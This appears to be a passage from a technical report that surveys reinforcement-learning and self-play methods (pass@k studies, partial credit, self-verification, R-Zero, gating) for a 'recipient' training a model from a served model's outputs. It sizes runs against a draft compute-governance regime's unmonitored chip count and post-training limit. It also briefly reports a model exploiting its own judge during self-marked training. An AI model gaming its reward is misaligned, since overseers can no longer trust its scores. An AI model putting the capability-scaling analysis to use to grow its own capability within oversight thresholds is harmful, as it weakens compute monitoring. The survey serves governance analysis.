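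The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as the starting models. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight starting model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, a starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. Similarly, in an interpretability study from September 2026, training fixed the model's answers to 29 problems, all of which the starting model had already solved within 64 samples.

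Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts tested.

### Which problems training gains and loses

The set of problems a model solves can change more than its pass@k does. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore compared models problem by problem, on tests that included mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and logic puzzles. For most models they drew 1,024 to 16,384 answers per problem, depending on the test. For OLMo-2, the smallest model, they drew 256 and tested only mathematics.

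| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of this turnover is luck. Suppose a model has a 1 in 4,096 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, both before and after training. If it gets 4,096 attempts before training and 4,096 after, it has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in each set. The problem will then look like a gain 23% of the time and like a loss 23% of the time. Because luck produces gains and losses equally often, it can't explain why ProRL lost 3.6 times as many problems as it gained, but it could explain some of the 48 gains.

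The totals also combine very different results. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, and the starting and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and the trained model only 30%. On three other puzzle types, an earlier version of ProRL still outperformed the starting model at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried.

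One likely cause of the losses is that trained models give less varied answers. Across 32 answers per problem, ProRL's average accuracy on mathematics rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of its final answers fell by half. As in the earlier example of methods A and B, a model that increasingly uses the approach that usually works can lose a rarer one that some problems need.

Training doesn't have to narrow a model in this way. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one by ordinary fine-tuning and one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With one attempt at each problem in the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO copy solved 40.8% and the fine-tuned copy 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO copy solved 55.1%, the starting model 63.2% and the fine-tuned copy 66.9%. But fine-tuning requires worked solutions, and a recipient would need a source for them.

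### Whether the starting model was only guessing

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gives the right final answer, however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Imperfect checkers can also make unsolved problems count as solved. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in 10,000 has a 56% chance of accepting at least one of 8,192 wrong answers.

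Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this is why starting models seem to catch up. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt counts only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If D of G attempts meet this standard, the score for the problem is

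1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. This is the chance that K attempts picked at random from the G include at least one of the D.

The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared too late to be in the starting model's training data. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, because the starting model soon found sound solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

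People would have taken too long to check so much reasoning, so Wen and colleagues used a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights as the judge. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand. But a judge that requires complete reasoning may reject a solution only because it is terse, which would count against a starting model that has not been trained to set out its work.

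Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read some solutions themselves. They took the AIME 2024 problems that were hard to guess and that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the trained model had one for four of six. This sample is too small to settle much. Their programming results are better evidence, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess, and the starting models caught up with the trained ones there too. But Wen and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), whose trained model kept a lead on recent programming problems. Guessing probably explains part of the starting models' catching up on AIME, but not all of it elsewhere.

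Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning even when nobody checks the reasoning itself. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and 30% of attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.47. In GRPO, sound attempts get an average advantage of about +1.2 and flawed ones about −0.5, so training favours sound reasoning.

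### Longer training on more kinds of task

According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA researchers behind ProRL suspected that earlier runs had covered only one subject and stopped before the model could explore properly. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe a longer run in *Scaling Up RL*, with 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy, which helped keep its output varied. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference with a recent version of the model so that the model could move further. They also skipped problems that the model always or never solved.

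Average scores rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came only from better formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tags. On harder puzzle categories, the model often made no meaningful progress. The starting model, with 1.5 billion weights, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, so bootstrapping alone doesn't explain the final result.

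Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite the original ProRL paper as evidence that long training can expand what a model can solve on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. Wu and colleagues' comparison supports some expansion of this kind, but also shows larger losses on other problems.

The run took about 16,000 H100-hours, or three weeks on 32 chips. It would take about six weeks on the 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. At the earlier rate of 10²² FLOP a week for 16 chips, the run would use about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is below the draft's limit for post-training, but the run would still need permission.

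### Partial credit before pass or fail

In a large mixed set of tasks, results on easier problems can hide results on the hardest ones, and each hard problem gets only a small share of the attempts. Sun and colleagues therefore built sets of similar problems that a model could not solve at all, then trained the model on one set at a time.

One set of problems is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a written programming language for the factories and made up new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in its initial training. In the family of puzzles they studied most, the factory must accept any robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

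The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If the puzzles were all equally hard, those 12,800 failures would put its success rate below about 1 in 4,000 with 95% confidence. Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward went nowhere, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then trained it in two stages:

1. **Partial credit.** The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed, so two failed programs could get different scores and the model could learn from the difference. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test.
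2. **Pass or fail.** Starting from that model, only a program that passed every test earned a reward. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then jumped within a short time to nearly 100%.

The finished model solved all the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", meaning sudden improvement after a long period with little visible progress.

Neither stage was enough alone. Partial credit can reward programs that are far from a solution. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct. A pass-or-fail reward avoids this problem but needs some successes to start from, which the first stage made slightly more common. Each training step covered 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so 450 steps included about 346,000 attempts. Even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would yield about 35 correct programs.

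For a recipient, this is the most important result in the dispute, because the model went from no observed successes to near-perfect accuracy without learning from a stronger model. The training required a puzzle generator and a verifier that could grade incomplete work, as a test suite can.

The method also failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. Partial credit rose a little, then levelled off, and no program passed every test. Sun and colleagues note that success depends on the model as well as the task, so a stronger starting model might do better.

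Another experiment replaced partial credit with practice on other puzzles. After some basic exercises, one copy of the model practised recognising patterns in the tape, while another practised treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. Both kinds of practice were about equally hard. The copy that had practised patterns then solved nearly all of the target puzzles, but the other's success rate stayed low. Difficulty alone is therefore not enough to tell which practice problems will help.

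### Easier versions of the same problem

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a simpler task to test several methods for training a model that starts with zero reward. The model sees a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, ten branches lead out from the centre and each has ten nodes. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved this version.

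Ordinary training failed, as expected. So did three algorithms that should help when success is rare:

- VinePPO scores each step of an attempt by having the model finish the attempt several times from before and after that step. If all of these continuations fail, both points have an estimated value of zero and the step gets no credit.
- Rewarding Progress uses a second model to finish the attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helpers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These did produce a signal, but the model being trained often ended up repeating words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers worked too differently from it.
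- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, to encourage variety. Training became unstable because nearly every attempt failed, and stabilising it didn't produce any successes.

All four methods worked on small graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the starting model already succeeded about 20% of the time.

When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, a model given ordinary training eventually solved the hard version too, with around 85% accuracy. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. It had learned a way of searching that also worked on larger graphs, although it had never received a reward on a hard one.

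But other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly, without ever going back to try another branch. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. To help, easy problems have to require the same method as the hard ones, which matches what Sun and colleagues found with Manufactoria.

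Making smaller graphs is trivial, and a recipient could also make easier versions of many puzzles and some programming tasks. It is much harder to find an easier version of an unsolved research problem that still takes the same idea to solve.

### Worked solutions from a teacher

In each round of Cai and colleagues' curriculum method, described earlier, the model trains on a teacher's solutions to twenty problems, then practises on problems chosen to suit its current ability. The model needs somewhat more than 32 attempts to solve ten of the twenty, and narrowly fails to solve the other ten within 256. The teacher's solutions include checks and alternative approaches.

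Cai and colleagues tested this on five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of 500 mathematics problems, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the curriculum method raised it by 9.8, equivalent to about three problems on a 30-problem AIME paper. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher from that of choosing suitable problems.

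How useful this is to a recipient depends on how strong the teacher was, and Cai and colleagues don't identify the teacher in their description of the method or the experimental setup. The model had failed 256 times on half of the chosen problems, so the teacher either was better at them or had other help, such as the answer. The result is good evidence that a little outside guidance can extend the range of problems a model solves, but not that a teacher no stronger than the model can provide that guidance.

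A recipient whose model has caught up with the served model would need another teacher. But the three rounds use solutions to only about sixty problems, which a few experts could write. The recipient could also use rationalisation, as in STaR, with the risks described earlier.

### What a gain in reliability is worth

These experiments differ in what counts as a new ability because they allow different numbers of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, the number Sun and colleagues used, and a 98% chance in 4,096, the number Wu and colleagues used in some comparisons.

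In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the trained model's accuracy on one attempt was about 40 points below the starting model's accuracy with 256 attempts. This suggests that a recipient could improve a lot just by more reliably producing solutions it can already find, although some of the starting model's solutions were probably guesses.

Reliability on short tasks can make a longer one possible, as with the 200-step job described earlier. Suppose a job consists of five graph-colouring problems like the one on which ProRL raised the success rate from 12% to 96%, and the recipient can check only the final result. The starting model would complete the job about once in 40,000 attempts, and the trained model would complete it 82% of the time.

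Sun and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems each involved one complication, such as a rotating container, gravity or several balls. Afterwards the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of these, such as a moving container with gravity, which it had almost never solved before. Accuracy was below 10% on much harder versions of the training problems. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising a starting position from which the ball repeats the same path forever.

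None of these experiments used a starting model with more than 32 billion weights. A larger model will usually begin with more correct solutions to reinforce, so it may need partial credit or easier problems less often. But partial credit and easier problems may be harder to provide for the problems it still fails.

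## Experiments in which the model sets its own tasks or marks its own answers

In most of the experiments so far, the model's answers were marked by something outside it, such as an answer key or a test suite, and the tasks came from people or a program. A recipient may have no such tasks or means of marking for the skills it wants to improve. It could then ask a model to invent problems and judge answers, and since 2024 researchers have tested how much a model can improve this way.

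### How much a model gains by judging its own answers

A model can learn from its own judgement only if it is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference as the generation-verification gap. A generator f writes many answers to each question, and a judge g scores them. If J(f) is the generator's average accuracy, and J(f, g) is the average after giving more weight to the answers the judge prefers, then

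gap(f, g) = J(f, g) − J(f).

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on every question, and 55% of the answers it marks as correct are correct. Its gap is 15 percentage points. If it passed wrong answers as often as right ones, the gap would be zero and training on its preferred answers would teach it nothing. A model that is 99% accurate can't have a gap above one point, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

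In "Mind the Gap" (Song et al., 2024), base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families each produced 128 answers per question, and a model judged each answer. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained little or nothing with most ways of judging. When models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the accuracy gained by filtering answers on those scores, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in initial training. Someone given a more capable model should therefore gain more from having it judge its own answers, at least in mathematics.

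The gains were very different on other tasks. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every size of Qwen2, including a model with 72 billion weights that got 41% of the questions right. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the same 72-billion-weight model solved 9% of the puzzles on an average attempt, and selecting answers by its own judgement raised this to 26%. Qwen2 models with 7 billion weights or fewer gained nothing. A short program can check a completed sudoku instantly, but a task being easy to check helps only if the model judging the answers can carry out the check.

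Song and colleagues also paired generators with different judges. The gap was larger with a stronger judge and smaller with a stronger generator, because a stronger generator's mistakes were harder to spot. A recipient that keeps the served model as a fixed judge should therefore see smaller gains as its own model improves.

They then repeated the loop with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. The share of problems the models could solve when given many attempts also fell, perhaps because the models rejected rare correct answers. For the two smaller models, part of the first round's improvement came only from putting answers in the required format.

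Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a simple account of why progress slows. They assume that a model's rate of improvement depends on the remaining gap between its ordinary answers and the ones it selects, and that training improves the ordinary answers faster. The gap then shrinks, and the model's uncertainty U after t rounds approaches a limit:

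U(t) ≈ U∞ + A e^(−ct).

A and c are constants that the researchers fit to the early part of a run. If the first round gains four points and each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed eight points. However, U measures how improbable the model's answers are according to the model's own probabilities, so a model that assigns more probability to wrong answers also appears to improve. The equation may describe when a loop will stop changing the model, but it is a poor guide to the model's accuracy at that point. The researchers' analysis also suggests that a small amount of outside judgement helps about equally whenever the developer adds it.

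### Rewards from agreement and confidence

Instead of asking the model for a verdict, a developer can calculate a reward from its answers. One common method samples N answers to a question and takes a majority vote. Answer y gets the reward

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common final answer, and 0 otherwise.

Another method rewards confidence, for example the average log-probability of an answer's tokens:

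r(y) = (1/|y|) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where |y| is the number of tokens. Neither method needs an answer key.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rewards sharpen the starting model, in the sense described earlier. With majority voting and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous model, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three updates. Actual training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction, whether or not the majority answer is right.

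He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the answer key on three sets of competition problems. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned the training settings for majority voting and for four confidence rewards, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, training ran for about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems, before getting worse.

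The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities favours short answers, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. The decline was slower with majority voting and with "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform.

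He and colleagues conclude that every reward of this kind rises and then falls, but their results include exceptions. With some settings, training on self-certainty caused no collapse but improved the model little. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions did not collapse during its majority-vote run. Runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while those on 512 or more did not. He and colleagues suggest that with so few problems the model memorises particular answers without changing its general behaviour.

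In one of the small runs, He et al. chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was usually wrong. Training made the model more certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other sets of problems improved. This is hard to explain if the reward works by teaching correct answers. They note a previous finding that early gains of this kind come partly from learning the right output format. A brief improvement under a reward the model generates itself is therefore weak evidence that the reward is accurate.

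How soon training collapsed depended largely on the starting model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary RLVR with an answer key. A recipient could therefore choose a model to train by testing how long each candidate lasts, since the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training runs. But larger models did not last longer. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, so a recipient can't assume that a stronger trailing model will keep the reward reliable for longer.

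The best result for majority voting came from training on the test problems without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 100 training passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, a majority vote among 1,024 answers was right 50.8% of the time; afterwards, a single answer was right 68.1% of the time. If training had only made the model more likely to give its original majority answers, its accuracy could not have exceeded 50.8%. Training on some problems must have changed the model's most common answer to others.

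This is evidence that training can take a model past the starting model's majority-vote score, but the gain is only about five problems. AIME 2024 is also old enough that the model may have seen the problems in its initial training. In all these majority-vote runs, people had written the problems, so the model lacked only the answers.

### When checking is easier than solving

Self-marking held up better on Countdown puzzles, where checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. The player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 8 make 24 as (8 − 5) × 7 + 3, which takes some searching to find but only three operations to check.

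He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 such puzzles and asked each model to mark its own expressions true or false. Both improved much more than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the marks became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own judge, but they then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. A 1.7-billion-weight model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two marking prompts, while the base model of the same size succeeded with only one.

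The description of the experiment does not make clear whether an exact scoring program also contributed to the self-marking reward. Either way, anyone can write such a program for Countdown, so a recipient would not need the model's marks. Self-marking would be more valuable on tasks that the model can check but a simple program cannot.

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested a stricter form of self-marking on such tasks. They started with Qwen3 models that had already been through post-training and gave them tens of thousands of mathematics, science and programming questions without answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and then put each solution through three checks:

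1. **Matching the question.** The model reads only the solution, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real question.
2. **Facts and logic.** The model looks for false statements and faulty steps.
3. **Correctness.** The model judges whether the solution is right.

It ran each check five times, and a solution had to pass all fifteen runs. If a single run passed 97% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones, and the verdicts were independent, 63% of correct solutions would pass all fifteen but only 0.5% of wrong ones would. In practice, a model repeats many of its errors, so the real filter is weaker.

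Lee and Liang fine-tuned each model on the solutions it had accepted. For each subject, the table shows the average gain on two tests, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The paper's abstract gives larger figures for Qwen3-4B, such as 16.7 points in mathematics, because it adds the gains on the two tests together.

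In programming, training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions made it worse. In mathematics, the gain fell from 8.4 points to 4.9 when the filter checked only whether each solution was correct, also five times. Very strict checks worked best with many solutions per question, because otherwise too few passed to train on.

A recipient with text-only access could get much of the same benefit without training. Lee and Liang had the original Qwen3-4B write up to eight solutions to each test problem and check them in the same way. It scored 68.0% on AIME 2026, compared with 69.3% for a single answer from the trained model and 59.3% for a single answer from the original. But this took up to 168 model calls per problem, whereas the trained model needed one.

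These results show that a model can improve in several subjects without an answer key for its training questions or a stronger teacher. But people had curated the questions, and Lee and Liang used tests with known answers to decide which version of each trained model to keep, so the process still used outside signals. They also ran the procedure only once, so the gains could still stop after two or three rounds, as they did in Song and colleagues' loops.

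### Absolute Zero and R-Zero: models that set their own tasks

A model trained without an answer key still needs problems of the right difficulty. In self-play, the model also writes those problems. It proposes tasks in one role and solves them in another, and it learns from the results in both roles.

Absolute Zero, introduced in 2025, uses a single model to both propose and solve programming tasks. The model writes a short program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program, and the output becomes part of the answer key. The model then practises predicting outputs, recovering inputs and writing programs to fit examples, the same kinds of task that Liu and colleagues used to measure learnable information. Its reward for proposing a task depends on how difficult it finds the task to solve. No human writes the training tasks, but the interpreter provides an outside signal that doesn't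 weaken as the model improves.

R-Zero, also from 2025, has no interpreter. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe how it starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times. If s is the share of its attempts that give the most common answer, the Challenger's reward is

min(s, 1 − s) − λP,

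where P is the share of the current batch with similar wording and λ sets the size of this penalty. Ignoring the penalty, a question on which half the attempts agree earns 0.5, while one on which 90% agree earns 0.1. The Solver then trains on the questions with the majority answer as the key, and the two copies take turns training.

R-Zero rewards the Challenger most for questions that split the Solver's answers, but the majority vote that supplies the answer key is least reliable on those questions. If the Solver's answers agreed more often, the answer keys would be better, but the Solver would have less to learn from them.

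Li and colleagues compared both systems with their own version of R-Zero, called R-Diverse. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, after three rounds for R-Zero and five for R-Diverse.

| System | Outside signal during training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero | None beyond a formula for comparing wording | 49.1 | 54.7 |
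| R-Diverse | A separate code-writing model and an encoder, used to detect repetition | 52.6 | 56.5 |

Unlike Absolute Zero, which practised programming, R-Zero practised the subject of the tests, so its lead doesn't mean that a majority vote is a better verifier than an interpreter. When Li and colleagues also counted three tests of general reasoning, Absolute Zero scored slightly higher than R-Zero on the larger model.

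R-Zero's gains didn't last. The smaller model's score fell from 49.1 in the third round to 42.9 in the fifth, almost back to where it started, and the larger model's score fell to 53.1. A recipient would need a test with known correct answers to tell when to stop, and that test would be another outside signal.

### Whether self-play reaches new problems

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) applied the pass@k comparison from the last section to Absolute Zero. It tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 and 7 billion weights on two programming benchmarks and AIME. The self-play models solved more problems than the starting models when given a few attempts per problem, but fewer when given many.

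However, the starting models' advantage at large k was not statistically significant. Self-play may therefore preserve a model's range better than ordinary RLVR does, perhaps because the tasks keep changing, but the results don't show that self-play extends that range.

Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds, drawing on work by Wu and colleagues, that self-play can't reach a solution that the starting model gives zero probability. But a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so the argument rules out very little.

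The proposer wrote harder tasks over time, an advantage over a fixed set of problems. Final accuracy fell by 2% when Chae and colleagues rewarded the proposer most for tasks that the solver got right half the time, although the earlier calculations suggested this might help. Both models' output also became less varied during training, the solver's faster than the proposer's.

### Repetition hidden by varied wording

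Li and colleagues trace R-Zero's decline to repetition that its penalty doesn't detect. The penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so the Challenger can avoid it by reusing questions from earlier rounds or by changing the story and keeping the method. For example, a question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits needs the same pair of equations as one about vehicles and wheels.

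During R-Zero's training, the Solver practised a narrowing set of methods, even as the questions were described in increasingly varied ways. The repetition penalty fell, which suggested growing variety, but when Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%.

R-Diverse compares methods instead of wording. A separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short program that solves it, with neutral names in place of chickens or cars. An encoder converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs end up close together. If m is the new question's similarity to its nearest predecessor and a is its average similarity to all earlier questions, the extra penalty is

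0.5 × max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, a − 0.25).

A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 therefore loses 0.25, half the maximum reward for difficulty. R-Diverse also mixes old questions into the Solver's training to preserve its earlier skills.

With these changes, the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, and average scores rose in all five rounds. Without the memory of earlier questions, the smaller model's final score was only 49.6, about the same as R-Zero's best. This is good evidence that repetition caused much of the decline. But more than half the questions were still repeats, and five rounds are too few to show that the improvement would continue. Despite the higher averages, the larger model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 16.7% to 12.2%.

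R-Diverse still uses the Solver's majority vote as the answer key. Its outside help comes from two models that other developers trained, which identify repeated methods but don't mark answers. A recipient could download such models easily. R-Diverse would be harder to use in subjects where a short program can't represent how to solve a problem.

### Filtering tasks before training on them

Varied tasks don't help if the tasks are defective. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-play depends more on the reward or on a "gate", a filter that decides which tasks the model may train on.

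Qwen3-4B-Base both set the tasks and attempted them. It wrote a Python program and an input, then tried to predict the output. With the gate on, a task entered the training pool only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. The gate did not check whether the model's answer was right or whether the task was useful. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format could enter.

The researchers combined the gate with different rewards. In some runs, the interpreter's output determined whether the solver was marked right. In others, the solver wrote sixteen answers, and each answer's reward was the fraction of the sixteen that agreed with it. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed, as judged by either the interpreter's output or the proposer's own claimed answer.

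They repeated the experiment in a made-up language with fifteen operations, in which every valid expression gives one whole number. The model had no previous training in this language. The table gives final accuracy; the starting model scored 14% in Python and 53% in the made-up language.

| Gate | Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Python | Made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 61% |
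| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claimed answer | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claimed answer | Interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claimed answer | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the gate improved and every run without it collapsed. Rewarding agreement between attempts worked almost as well as using the interpreter's answers, provided the interpreter had first removed the bad tasks. This is probably because correct attempts all match when a program has one definite output, while mistakes tend to differ from each other.

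Without the gate, many tasks have no definite answer, and the solver can earn the agreement reward only by giving the same answer every time. Pu and colleagues found that these tasks earned more reward than good ones and so had the most effect on training. Within about 200 steps, the solver was in almost complete agreement with itself and almost always wrong. Once all sixteen answers agree, GRPO's advantages are zero, so training does nothing to correct a wrong answer.

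Checking the solver's answers against the interpreter didn't keep the Python runs from failing either. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python happened to store the items in a set, so the recorded output was partly arbitrary and the solver had no way to predict it.

The made-up language can't produce ambiguous outputs, and in that language the runs that used the interpreter to judge the solver stayed close to their starting accuracy even without the gate. So the paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without a gate is true of preventing collapse only where tasks can be ambiguous. The gains in this language were also small. Each score comes from 150 test items and has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the table is better evidence of collapse than of learning.

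When the gate was off and the solver's reward came from agreement, using the interpreter to judge the proposer caused a faster collapse than judging the proposer by its own claimed answers. Pu and colleagues suggest that the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner, more uniform tasks, on which the solver could learn to agree with itself more quickly. Adding a reliable signal to one part of the loop therefore doesn't necessarily make the whole loop more reliable.

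### How strict the gate has to be

Pu and colleagues next let a fixed share of invalid tasks through the gate, with both rewards coming from the model. At 5%, the solver's agreement already began to diverge from its true accuracy on the training tasks, but its test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at 20%, but dropped to 0.4% at 40%.

This collapse did not show up in the average score on a broader set of tests, which was still slightly above the starting model's when 40% of invalid tasks got through. A recipient who tracked only a general score could therefore keep training a model that had already failed at the task it was practising.

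The collapse also came sooner than theory for a fixed set of tasks predicts. Under that theory, training makes a model worse only when the filter accepts bad items more often than good ones, and this filter accepted every good one. But in self-play, bad tasks also affect which tasks the model proposes next, so the damage can compound.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of invalid tasks through. Accuracy matched the strict run's until step 400, but by step 500 it was 48%, compared with 69% for the strict run. Pu and colleagues conclude that loosening the gate is harmful even after the model has stabilised. But the run that let 5% through from the beginning did almost as well as the strict one, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

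A strict gate may not be enough for every task. The mathematics problems that He and colleagues used have definite answers and would pass a similar gate, yet majority-vote training on them collapsed. The difference may be that Qwen3-4B's most common answer is usually right when it traces a short program but often wrong on competition mathematics. Pu and colleagues also trained for at most 700 steps, while the most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to fail.

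Even the stable runs stopped improving. When the proposer and solver both learned from the interpreter, the model improved quickly for 160 steps while it was adding new tasks. It then improved more slowly by practising old ones until about step 440, when it stalled. In the strict run without interpreter rewards, fewer than 1% of new proposals eventually entered the pool. Letting in invalid tasks didn't help, because the run was short of valid tasks at a suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, which would also follow from Liu and colleagues' theory of learnable information.

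For programming, a recipient could easily set up this kind of check by running each program twice. Many other subjects have no equivalent test. A badly worded physics question can have two reasonable answers, and a model may choose the same one every time. To reject such a question, the recipient would need an expert, or a model that understands the subject well enough to notice the ambiguity.

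## Experiments in which a different model learns from the weaker one

The self-play runs stalled partly because the model received too little from outside itself. A recipient that has text from the served model and can train its own model has two models to draw on. Once the recipient's model has caught up, the served model's answers will often contain mistakes that the recipient's model would not make, so it is less obvious that training on them can help. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student, even when the teacher is weaker.

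### Weak-to-strong generalisation

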